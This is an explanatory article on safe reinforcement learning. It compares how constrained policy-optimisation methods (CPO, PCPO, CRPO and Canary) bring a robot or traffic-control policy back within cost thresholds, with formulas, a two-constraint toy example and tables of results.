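# How safe reinforcement learning recovers from constraint violations: projection, one-at-a-time repair and penalties compared

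## What does it mean for a learning agent to be outside its safety constraints?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts in many small steps. Safe reinforcement learning adds costs, which are signals that register unwanted events such as leaving a permitted area or falling over. Each cost has a threshold, the highest expected total that the designer allows, and the agent has to earn its reward without exceeding any of these thresholds.

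In practice, policies often exceed their limits. Some training runs begin with a policy that already does, and others cross a limit when an update raises a cost more than the algorithm predicted. The algorithm then has to change the policy until it meets every limit. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this: moving to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraints, repairing one constraint at a time, solving one optimisation problem over all of them, or adding a penalty to the objective. These methods share a definition of the problem and, for the most part, a way of predicting what an update will do.

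### Costs, thresholds and feasible policies

The definition is that of the constrained Markov decision process, a model to which Eitan Altman devoted a book in 1999. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought it to neural-network policies with an algorithm usually known as CPO, and much later work stays close to their notation. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The expected return of the policy is

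$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and thresholds $d_1, \dots, d_m$. Each cost has an expected total $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ of the same form, with the cost at each step in place of the reward. A policy is feasible if $J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ for every $i$, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. For an infeasible policy, the violation of constraint $i$ is the excess $c_i = J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i$.

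In the Circle task from the CPO experiments, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle. No walls keep the robot inside the region, and it only incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends outside. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that never came inside would have an expected cost of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A policy that leaves it outside for a fifth of the time, spread evenly, has an expected cost of 20. If the threshold were 10, the violation would be 10. When Achiam and colleagues trained their robots for reward alone, the resulting policies broke the constraint, so maximizing reward pushes the policy out of the feasible set.

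The thresholds apply to average costs, so a policy can be feasible despite some runs with very high costs, or infeasible even though most of its runs have low costs. To give bad runs more weight, *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) limits the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This changes what a threshold protects against, but recovery still means lowering one number for each violated constraint until it meets its threshold.

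### Recovery of a policy, of a state, of an action

Feasibility is a property of the whole policy, so recovery here happens between batches of experience, when the algorithm updates $\theta$. Related research uses nearly the same terms for events within a single run.

In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the agent has a second policy used only to avoid violating constraints. A learned function estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint after taking the action that the ordinary policy proposes. If the estimate exceeds a set level, the second policy acts instead and steers the agent back to safer states. On the Circle task, the second policy would take over as the robot neared the edge. The robot's state recovers, but the ordinary policy may keep proposing the same dangerous action. Confusingly, *Recovery RL* also describes the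 takeover as a kind of projection of the policy into a safe region.

A safety filter works on a still smaller scale. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace each unsafe action $u$ in state $x$ by the closest safe one:

$$\Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u} \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde u - u\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,\tilde u) \le 0,$$

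where the function $s$ describes the safe actions in that state. If a motor command may not exceed 0.4, the filter turns both 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.4. This gives protection at every time step, provided that someone can write down the set of safe actions beforehand. Policy-level methods need only the cost signal, and in return they control only an expectation. They may also project, but what they project is the parameter vector $\theta$, once per update.

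*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a feasible state as one from which a given policy will keep satisfying the constraints, and a feasible policy as one that has at least one such state. A policy that is feasible in this sense could still have an expected cost far above its threshold, because the expectation is taken over all the starting states.

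### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not run

An algorithm that tries to bring $J_{C_i}$ below $d_i$ has to estimate the cost of a new policy before trying it, usually with the advantage function. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ under $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Costs have advantages too, and a positive one means the action is expected to lead to more cost than the policy's average in that state.

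Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002 that the difference between two policies is an average of such advantages:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma}.$$

The average is over actions $a$ that the new policy $\pi'$ chooses and states $s$ from $d^{\pi'}$, the discounted distribution of the states that $\pi'$ visits. The formula is exact but not much use for planning an update, because there is no data yet on which states $\pi'$ visits. Achiam and colleagues replace $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$, the distribution under the current policy, which the algorithm can sample. The result is a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's reward or cost from the current policy's data. It is accurate to first order for very small policy changes but can be badly off for large ones, since the new policy may reach states that the current one never visited.

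So the algorithm keeps the change small by accepting only policies inside a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current one is at most some $\delta$. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The algorithm limits the divergence rather than the change in $\theta$ because a tiny change in one parameter may transform the robot's behaviour, while a large change in another may have no effect.

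Close to the current parameters, one can write all this in terms of the parameter change $\Delta = \theta - \theta_k$. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at $\Delta = 0$, so the first term that matters is quadratic, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H \Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence (also the Fisher information matrix). $H$ is the ruler of the trust region: it fixes how long a step in any direction is. The reward and the costs become straight lines. With $g$ for the gradient of the reward and $b_i$ for the gradient of cost $i$, the CPO update solves

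$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^T\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + b_i^T\Delta \le 0 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H\Delta \le \delta.$$

The vector $g$ is the policy gradient. To estimate it from samples, algorithms take the direction that makes each sampled action more likely and weight it by that action's advantage. They estimate $b_i$ the same way, using the cost advantages.

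### How policies come to break their thresholds

The most obvious cause is an initial policy that nobody made safe. Achiam and colleagues show that an idealised version of their update keeps every policy feasible if the first one is feasible, but random network weights don't guarantee that. For example, a legged robot that cannot yet stand will break a limit on falls from its first episode.

An update can also make a feasible policy exceed the cost threshold because the algorithm approximates a curved cost function as linear. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) bounds this error. If the gradient of the cost changes at a rate of at most $L$, the linear prediction for a step $\Delta$ is wrong by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$. Halving the step therefore halves the predicted progress but quarters the error bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based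 Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound of the same form on how far one update from a feasible policy can overshoot the threshold. Because $L$ is unknown for a neural network, Dai and colleagues compare predicted with actual changes after each update and resize the trust region accordingly.

CPO has a different safeguard. It shortens the proposed step until the sampled surrogate satisfies the constraints, which catches errors of linearisation but not the error of the surrogate itself. For the latter Achiam and colleagues prove a worst case: the new cost is at most

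$$d_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the factor in front of $\epsilon_i$ is about 1,400. An advantage of just 0.01 would then permit an overshoot of 14, more than the whole threshold in the Circle illustration. In their experiments CPO stayed far closer to its limits than that, so the bound is better read as an explanation of why violations remain possible than as a forecast of their size.

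Noise can also put a policy outside its constraints. The algorithm estimates $c_i$, $b_i$ and $H$ from a limited number of runs, so a policy that training has pushed right up to its threshold will land on the wrong side of it by chance alone. Belouadah and colleagues therefore consider it too aggressive to aim for the exact boundary in one update, and they remove only a fraction of the violation at a time. Errors become more likely with more constraints. Kim and colleagues write that the likelihood of a wrong policy gradient grows exponentially with the number of constraints, though this is imprecise because a probability cannot grow exponentially for long. If each of five independent estimates is right nine times in ten, all five are right only 59% of the time.

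Averaging over more runs would reduce noise. It would do nothing about bias, and the literature has documented two kinds.

The cost that an algorithm estimates can differ from the cost that a benchmark measures. Common benchmarks add up costs over an episode of fixed length, without discounting, and compare the sum with the threshold. The advantage-based surrogate assumes an endless run with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it gives a cost at step 500 a weight of less than 0.7%, though the benchmark counts that cost in full. Dai and colleagues tested the surrogate in a simple environment where an agent travels along a line and its cost depends on its position. The relative error of the predicted change in cost exceeded 1.0, so the surrogate was less accurate than an estimator that always predicts no change, which would have an error of exactly 1.0.

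The paper's own algorithm, CGPO, computes gradients by differentiating through the simulator. On a simulated reaching arm, it violated constraints in 14% of the updates in the safety-critical range, compared with 31% for CPO. I would give more weight to the direct measurement of the error than to this comparison, because CGPO also has more precise gradients than CPO, and only some simulators can provide them.

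The other bias is in the critic, the network that learns to estimate future costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that critics systematically underestimate costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An agent trying to keep costs down will choose the action with the lower estimate, which is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the remaining one. That estimate averages 4.5, although the true cost is 5. Gao and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found underestimation in both CPO and PID Lagrangian, a method that adjusts a weight on the constraint much as a thermostat adjusts heat.

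It is harder to tell how much of the violation this bias causes. The proposed remedy adds an extra cost near states that have proved unsafe before, and violations fall, but the extra cost would make an unbiased critic more cautious too. The direction of the error still matters for recovery, because an algorithm that underestimates its costs will also underestimate its violation and may stop recovering before the policy satisfies its constraints again.

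### When one update is enough

The size of a violation alone is a poor guide to how far the parameters must move to remove it. Belouadah and colleagues point out that the distance also depends on the slope. For a violation $c$ with gradient $b$, the shortest parameter change that removes it, according to the linear model, has length $c/\|b\|$. In the Circle illustration, where the violation is 10, the boundary is half a step away if a step of length 1 in the best direction lowers the expected cost by 20, but five steps away if the same step lowers it by only 2.

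Whether one update can bring the policy back within the constraint depends on the trust region. With distances measured by $H$, one update can reduce the linearised cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^T H^{-1} b}$. If the violation $c$ is no larger than this, some policy in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, and the ordinary CPO update will satisfy it while still optimising for reward. Dai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a spherical trust region in parameter space, where the update problem has no solution exactly when the constraint is violated and its boundary lies beyond the sphere.

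Kim and colleagues call this second situation an infeasible starting case, though a bad update late in training can also cause it. No policy within one allowed update satisfies all the constraints, so the problem of maximising reward subject to them has no solution, and the algorithm needs another rule. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes CPO and its relatives as switching to a separate recovery step at this point. *SB-TRPO* itself doesn't switch, and instead requires every update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. Because the test uses estimates of $c$ and $b$, an algorithm can also misidentify which of the two situations it is in.

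### A running example with two constraints

With several constraints the geometry gets more interesting, and Kim and colleagues provide a toy problem that shows it in two dimensions. A point $(x_1, x_2)$ stands for the policy parameters, and a loss stands for negative reward:

$$\min_{x_1,x_2}\; \sqrt{p^2 + 4q^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; x_1 - 2x_2 \le 0,$$

where $p = 2 + x_2 + \sqrt{3}\,x_1$ and $q = 4 + x_1 - \sqrt{3}\,x_2$.

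The search starts at $(-2.5, -3)$. $H is the identity matrix, so distances are Euclidean, and the trust-region size $\delta$ is 0.5. The condition $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 \le 0.5$ therefore limits each step to a length of 1. The example has no robot or sampling, and its constraints are linear, so it leaves out most of the causes of violation above and deals only with which direction to move.

| | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 |
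|---|---|---|
| Requirement | $x_1 \ge 0$ | $x_1 - 2x_2 \le 0$ |
| Cost, with threshold 0 | $-x_1$ | $x_1 - 2x_2$ |
| Violation at the start | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Gradient of the cost | $(-1, 0)$ | $(1, -2)$ |
| Distance to the boundary | 2.5 | $3.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.57$ |

Constraint 2 has the larger violation but the nearer boundary, because its cost is steeper. Both boundaries are more than one step away, so this is an infeasible start. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is the origin, about 3.9 away, so no method can satisfy both in fewer than four updates.

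The two gradients have a negative inner product, $-1$, so the quickest way to reduce either violation increases the other. A full step against constraint 1 leads to $(-1.5, -3)$, reducing its violation from 2.5 to 1.5 but raising that of constraint 2 from 3.5 to 4.5. A full step against constraint 2 cuts its violation by 2.24 and adds 0.45 to the other. The constraints are still compatible, and a full step straight towards the origin lowers their violations by 0.64 and 0.90 respectively.

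Reward complicates the choice further. The loss is 14.4 at the start and falls to zero at about $(-1.87, 1.23)$, which violates constraint 1. The best feasible point is $(0, 1.98)$, with a loss of 4.1. A full step that follows the loss alone would reduce the violation of constraint 2 to 1.28 but raise the violation of constraint 1 to 2.82.

The same two constraints also show why testing each one separately is not enough to detect an infeasible start. From the point $(-0.9, -1.5)$, the boundary of constraint 1 is 0.9 away and that of constraint 2 is 0.94 away. A single step could therefore correct either violation, but not both, because the nearest point that satisfies both constraints is still the origin, 1.75 away.

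## How is a policy moved back when one constraint is violated?

When a policy violates a single constraint, the update has to move down the slope of that constraint's cost. How far it should move, and whether it should also pursue reward, is less clear. CPO keeps each step inside a trust region and ignores reward when no step inside it can satisfy the constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) proposed PCPO, which first takes a full reward step and then moves as far as it must to satisfy the constraint.

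### The CPO update and its feasibility test

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues solve CPO's update problem in an equivalent form, the dual, which has only one unknown for the trust region and one for each constraint. For a single constraint they derive the answer in closed form. The step is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the length of the step and $\nu$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost relative to the reward. If the best step for reward already satisfies the constraint, $\nu$ is zero. Otherwise $\nu$ is just large enough for the step to end on the linearised boundary. CPO computes both numbers afresh at every update, whereas many penalty methods carry a multiplier over from one update to the next.

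The formula only works if the trust region and the constraint set overlap. To check this, CPO compares $c^2/s$, the squared length of the shortest step to the boundary, with the limit of $2\delta$, where $s = b^T H^{-1} b$. If $c^2/s$ is larger, CPO has to recover from an infeasible policy, but from a feasible one it can ignore the constraint, because every allowed step satisfies it. (The proof in the CPO supplement writes the trust region without the factor $\tfrac12$, so its $\delta$ is twice the one used here. Anyone who mixes the two conventions will get the wrong test.)

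After a small violation, the constraint boundary often still runs through the trust region, so a feasible update still exists. Yang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write as if any violation made the update infeasible.

The test depends on an accurate estimate of the slope $b$. If the estimate is too steep, the boundary looks closer than it is, and CPO may continue with ordinary updates when it should be recovering. Achiam and colleagues found that overestimated slopes led the algorithm to take unsafe steps with their four-legged and humanoid robots. To correct this, they made the cost-advantage estimator give less weight to events far in the future by setting the relevant parameter to 0.5 instead of 1. A value of 0.92 worked nearly as well.

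### The recovery step

When the test fails, CPO drops the reward from the update and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The direction $-H^{-1}b$ gives the largest predicted fall in cost for a given KL divergence, and the square root scales the step to reach the edge of the trust region.

This rule follows from CPO's ordinary update. Suppose the policy violates the constraint and the ordinary update ends on the boundary. By Pythagoras's theorem, a full step of length $\sqrt{2\delta}$ consists of a part of length $c/\sqrt{s}$ that leads straight to the boundary and a sideways part of length $\sqrt{2\delta - c^2/s}$ that improves the reward. The sideways part shrinks as the violation grows and disappears exactly when the feasibility test fails. Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery step as this limit. CPO's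 direction therefore doesn't jump when it switches from the ordinary update to the recovery step.

Inverting $H$ would take far too much computation for a neural network, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, which improves its answer with each iteration. After the step, CPO runs the same line search as in its ordinary updates.

The paper's pseudocode keeps the same check during recovery, that the sampled surrogate satisfies the constraint. This is odd, because a recovery step is only needed when, under the linear model, no allowed policy can pass. A usable check would have to be weaker, such as requiring the estimated cost to fall. When Yang and colleagues ran CPO without the search, the reward varied more but the policies satisfied the constraint slightly sooner.

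CPO's worst-case bound on the cost doesn't cover recovery, since it applies only to policies that solve the ordinary update problem. To reduce the need for recovery, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin. They train a second network to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state (within 20 time steps for the larger robots) and add this probability to the cost. The algorithm then starts correcting before the true cost reaches its threshold. In their experiments, the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, though CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without it. The experiments track reward and cost over whole training runs without isolating recovery steps, so they give little evidence on how quickly a badly infeasible policy recovers.

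### Projecting onto the constraint

PCPO has no feasibility test and no separate recovery rule. Each update begins with an ordinary step of TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a standard method that ignores constraints and moves to the edge of the trust region in the best direction for reward. If the resulting policy breaks the linearised constraint, PCPO replaces it with the nearest policy that doesn't. In the notation used so far, the whole update is

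$$\Delta = \eta H^{-1} g \;-\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{c + \eta\, b^T H^{-1} g}{b^T M^{-1} b}\right) M^{-1} b, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^T H^{-1} g}}.$$

The first term is the reward step. The numerator of the fraction is the violation that the linear model predicts after that step, and the second term removes that predicted violation. A single linear constraint with a nonzero slope always has a nearest point that satisfies it, so the formula gives an answer however large the violation is.

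The matrix $M$ determines what "nearest" means. With $M = H$, PCPO looks for the policy whose behaviour differs least, in KL divergence, from that of the policy produced by the reward step. With $M$ as the identity matrix, it minimises the $L^2$ distance between parameters. The two versions share the reward step but correct the violation in different directions, and can converge to different policies.

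### Both methods on the second constraint

Constraint 2 of the running example shows the difference. It is violated by 3.5, and the maximum step is 1. The two versions of PCPO are identical here because $H$ is the identity matrix.

For CPO, $c^2/s = 3.5^2/5 = 2.45$, which exceeds $2\delta = 1$, so one update cannot reach the constraint boundary. CPO therefore takes the recovery step $(-0.45, 0.89)$, which lowers the violation by $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, to 1.26. This reduces $c^2/s$ to 0.32, below $2\delta$, so the ordinary update is feasible again. In this example, a plain reward step happens to land well inside the feasible region, so CPO satisfies the constraint after two updates.

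PCPO needs one update. Its reward step leads to $(-2.82, -2.05)$ and lowers the violation to 1.28, almost as much as CPO's recovery step does, because the best directions for reward and for constraint 2 are close in this example. The projection then adds $(-0.26, 0.51)$ and brings the policy to the boundary. The total step has a length of about 1.57, well outside the trust region.

| | Start | CPO, one update | CPO, two updates | PCPO, one update |
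|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | $(-2.5, -3)$ | $(-2.95, -2.11)$ | $(-3.20, -1.14)$ | $(-3.08, -1.54)$ |
| Violation of constraint 2 | 3.5 | 1.26 | none | none |
| Violation of constraint 1 | 2.5 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Length of the last step | | 1 | 1 | 1.57 |

Both methods make constraint 1 worse, as one would expect of updates that take no account of it.

PCPO lands exactly on the boundary because the constraint is linear. If the cost instead curved upwards, with its slope increasing by 1 per unit of distance, the linear prediction would be too low. Ignoring the reward step, a bounded step of length 1 would end 0.5 above its prediction, with a violation of 1.76. A projection of length 1.57 would have a predicted violation of zero and an actual violation of 1.22. The projection still leaves the smaller violation, so leaving the trust region isn't necessarily a mistake.

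But the error grows with the square of the distance. From a violation of 10, the projection would be 4.47 long and its error would be 10, so the violation would still be 10. A violation of 20 would grow to 40. The bounded step would leave violations of 8.26 and 18.26, and CPO would then measure the slope again before going further. Bounded steps are slower, but an unbounded projection relies on the linear model far from the current policy, where the model is least reliable.

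### What PCPO's bounds establish

For a feasible starting policy, Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound on the cost as for CPO. Their argument uses the fact that projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any point already in the set. The current policy is in the set, so the projected policy is no further from it than the reward step's result was, and the whole update stays within the trust region.

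If the current policy is infeasible, this argument fails. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one can then be as large as

$$\delta + \frac{c^2}{2\,b^T H^{-1} b}.$$

In the quadratic approximation, this again follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The part of the step that leads to the boundary has length $c/\sqrt{s}$, and the sideways part is no longer than the original reward step. In the running example, the bound is $0.5 + 1.225 = 1.725$ and the actual value is 1.23, more than double the $\delta$ of 0.5. The paper's derivation assumes the violation is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

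With this larger divergence in place of $\delta$, the worst-case cost after an update becomes

$$d + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\left(\delta + \frac{c^2}{2\,b^T H^{-1} b}\right)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the same advantage term as in CPO's bound.

PCPO's update formula, bounds and experiments all have a single constraint, but the paper proposes an extension to several constraints by alternating projections, which project onto each constraint set in turn. The objection that PCPO can handle only one constraint is therefore too strong. Another objection to using it for recovery is that it comes without a proof that an infeasible policy will recover.

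The part about recovery holds up, and the paper's own formula makes it sharper. To remove a violation $c$ according to the surrogate, the new policy needs an average cost advantage of $-(1-\gamma)c$ or lower. The largest advantage in absolute value, $\epsilon$, must then be at least $(1-\gamma)c$. Putting this into the bound shows that the violation it allows after the update is at least

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\;c.$$

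The paper uses $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$ for its robot tasks, which makes the factor in front of $c$ equal to 2.8. For its traffic tasks, with $\gamma = 0.999$, the factor is about 14. At these settings the theorem cannot guarantee that an update reduces the violation.

The paper also has a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the constraint set is closed and convex. If PCPO could project exactly onto such a set, it would recover in a single update. Recovery is difficult because the linear approximation PCPO uses differs from the true constraint set, and the theorem doesn't account for that difference. This doesn't mean that PCPO fails to recover, since worst-case bounds of this type are very loose for CPO as well, but the case for PCPO rests on experiments.

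### PCPO's own experiments

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on the Circle task, on a Gather task in which a robot collects apples while avoiding harmful objects, and on two traffic simulations, Grid and Bottleneck. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep them red for too long. In Bottleneck, it steers a group of autonomous vehicles through a merge without holding up human drivers. Each result is an average over five training runs.

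Across the tasks, PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15% more reward than the earlier methods. For the same improvement in reward, a simple point-shaped robot accumulated 66 times less violation under PCPO than under CPO in Circle and 15 times less in Gather. In the traffic tasks, the paper reports 85.15% less violation than CPO in Grid and 5.42 times less in Bottleneck. PCPO kept its advantage when the researchers set the threshold to zero and shrank the safe area, conditions in which CPO needed more recovery steps. It also did so when they cut the data for each update to 1% of the original amount, although both algorithms then became more erratic.

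These are large differences, but the settings favour PCPO. All algorithms used $\delta = 10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the value in the CPO paper. This makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter but doesn't limit PCPO's projection. In the running example, with a maximum step of 0.1, CPO would need 15 recovery steps before its ordinary update became feasible again, while PCPO would still reach the boundary in one update. Each extra update adds to CPO's total when violations are summed over training. The experiments also left out the learned safety margin that CPO had used in most of its original tests. PCPO may well recover faster with larger trust regions too, but its lead would probably be smaller.

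Projecting with the $L^2$ distance generally kept the cost lower than projecting with the KL divergence, but the reward fluctuated more. The KL version improved the reward more steadily, but in Grid it violated the constraint more than TRPO, which does not account for constraints. Yang and colleagues traced this to the matrix $H$, which was ill-conditioned because the KL divergence rose steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method were too few to approximate $H^{-1}b$ well, so the projection moved the policy in a wrong direction. With 20 iterations, the approximation improved and the violations fell.

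CPO's recovery step also depends on $H^{-1}b$, so it shares this weakness with projection. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, a paper from a different group, criticise both algorithms for the amount of computation that $H^{-1}$ requires and for lacking a theory of the error that their linear and quadratic approximations introduce. Their algorithm, CUP, still improves the reward and then projects, but it carries out both steps by gradient-based optimisation without linearising the constraint. This should remove one source of error from a long projection, though the surrogate's own error remains.

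### Restoring the mean before the tail

So far the constraint has been a limit on the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to a limit on the probability of a very costly run, and this changes what recovery has to achieve. Their algorithm, Canary, is meant to keep the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a limit $\ell$ at or below a small $\varepsilon$. Estimating such a probability directly is difficult, since few runs exceed the limit. Canary therefore uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability using only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. The policy satisfies the probability limit if

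$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 - (\ell - \mu)^2 \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu \le \ell.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the factor in front of $\sigma^2$ is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean can be at most 80.

The condition on the mean is essential because the squared term does not show whether the mean is above or below the limit. In the same example, a policy with a mean cost of 220 would also have $B = 0$, even though that mean is far above the limit. An algorithm trying to reduce $B$ from a mean of 170 could do so by raising the mean cost, which would make the policy more dangerous.

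Canary avoids this by choosing between three kinds of update:

1. It first computes the lowest mean cost that any policy in the trust region can reach, according to the surrogate. If even that exceeds $\ell$, the update minimises the mean cost and nothing else.
2. If the mean can meet its limit, Canary looks for the lowest value of $B$ among the policies in the trust region that keep the mean at or below $\ell$. If that value is still positive, the update minimises $B$ while respecting the limit on the mean.
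3. If both conditions are within reach, the update maximises reward subject to both.

Suppose a policy has a mean cost of 170 and each update can lower it by at most 10. The first update reduces the mean to 160, exactly as CPO's recovery step would. The next can just reach 150, so Canary starts reducing the tail cost, either by lowering the mean further or by making the cost less variable. The update includes reward again only when the policy can satisfy the tail bound as well.

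Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound for recovery steps, which the CPO paper didn't. After an update that minimises only the mean, the true mean cost is at most the old mean plus an error term of the same form as CPO's. This limits how much a recovery step can raise the mean cost but doesn't guarantee that the step lowers it. For the other two kinds of update, the new mean is at most $\ell$ plus that error term. None of the updates is guaranteed to meet the limit on the tail probability. The error term contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma_c)^2$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The paper's experiments use $\gamma_c = 1$, which makes the error term infinite, so the bounds don't limit the mean cost in those runs.

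The experiments cover a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot that navigates around hazards and a small grid world with icy tiles, with 30 training runs each. Canary kept the average probability of exceeding the cost limit within the permitted 2% over the second half of training in 100% of runs for the walking robot, 87% for the navigating robot and 87% for the grid world. For a variant of CPO that limits the average cost of the worst runs, the figures were 0%, 87% and 53%. The trade-off was that Canary earned lower reward in all three environments, for example 81 against 123 for the walking robot. The paper doesn't test the recovery rule separately from the tail bound, so it is unclear how much the order of repair contributed.

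Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance, so it is often much stricter than necessary. In the two robot environments, the average $B$ over the second half of training was still positive in every run. These policies never fully recovered by the criterion that Canary enforces, although 56 of the 60 runs met the actual limit of 2%.

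## What happens when violated constraints are repaired one at a time?

The easiest way to handle several constraints is for each update to pick one violated constraint, reduce that violation and leave the others for later. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) built constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) on this idea and proved that it approaches the best feasible policy from any starting point, a guarantee that CPO and PCPO lack. But when constraints conflict, each repair undoes part of the previous one, and recovery can take far more updates than the distance to the feasible set suggests.

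### One update of CRPO

CRPO adds a small tolerance $\eta$ to every threshold. One update then goes as follows:

1. For the reward and for each cost, estimate the expected total that follows each action under the current policy.
2. Average these values to get an estimate $\bar J_i$ of each expected cost.
3. If $\bar J_i \le d_i + \eta$ for every constraint, save the policy in a list and take one step that increases the reward.
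4. Otherwise, choose any constraint with $\bar J_i > d_i + \eta$ and take one step that reduces its cost, ignoring the reward and the other costs.

After $T$ updates, CRPO picks one policy at random from the saved list and returns it.

The steps can come from any standard unconstrained training method. If that method is TRPO, a repair is essentially CPO's recovery step. But CPO returns to its combined update as soon as one step can reach the constraint boundary, whereas CRPO updates only to reduce violated costs until every estimated cost is within tolerance, and then updates only to increase the reward until a cost exceeds its tolerance again.

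This test replaces a Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier grows while its constraint is violated and takes time to shrink afterwards, so it can keep lowering a cost long after the policy has met the threshold. CRPO stops reducing the cost at the next update. It carries only the policy from one update to the next, so there is no multiplier to initialize and no multiplier learning rate to tune. It can also start from a policy that violates the constraints, because a repair needs only the gradient of one cost, which the algorithm can estimate however large the violation is.

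### Nine updates in the running example

In the running example, each full step to repair constraint 1 worsens constraint 2 by 1, and each full step to repair constraint 2 worsens constraint 1 by 0.45. These amounts never change because the constraints are linear and every step has length 1.

Kim and colleagues use this problem to illustrate sequential repair in a fixed order, with the first constraint repaired before the second. The table compares two methods. One follows that order with $\eta = 0$, finishing the current constraint before moving to another, and the other always repairs the larger violation.

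| Update | Fixed order: repaired | Violation of 1 | Violation of 2 | Largest first: repaired | Violation of 1 | Violation of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.50 | 3.50 | | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2 | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 6.50 | 2 | 2.39 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 4.26 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.39 | 2.03 | 1 | 0.39 | 2.03 |
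| 6 | 2 | 0.84 | none | 2 | 0.84 | none |
| 7 | 1 | none | 0.79 | 1 | none | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.29 | none | 2 | 0.29 | none |
| 9 | 1 | none | none | 1 | none | none |

Both paths take nine updates and end at $(0.71, 0.58)$, and they coincide from the fifth update onward. Every order takes exactly nine updates, including a random one. The position depends only on how many times each constraint has been repaired, and satisfying both constraints takes at least five repairs of constraint 1 and four of constraint 2. No order repairs either constraint more often than that, because the constraint would already be satisfied.

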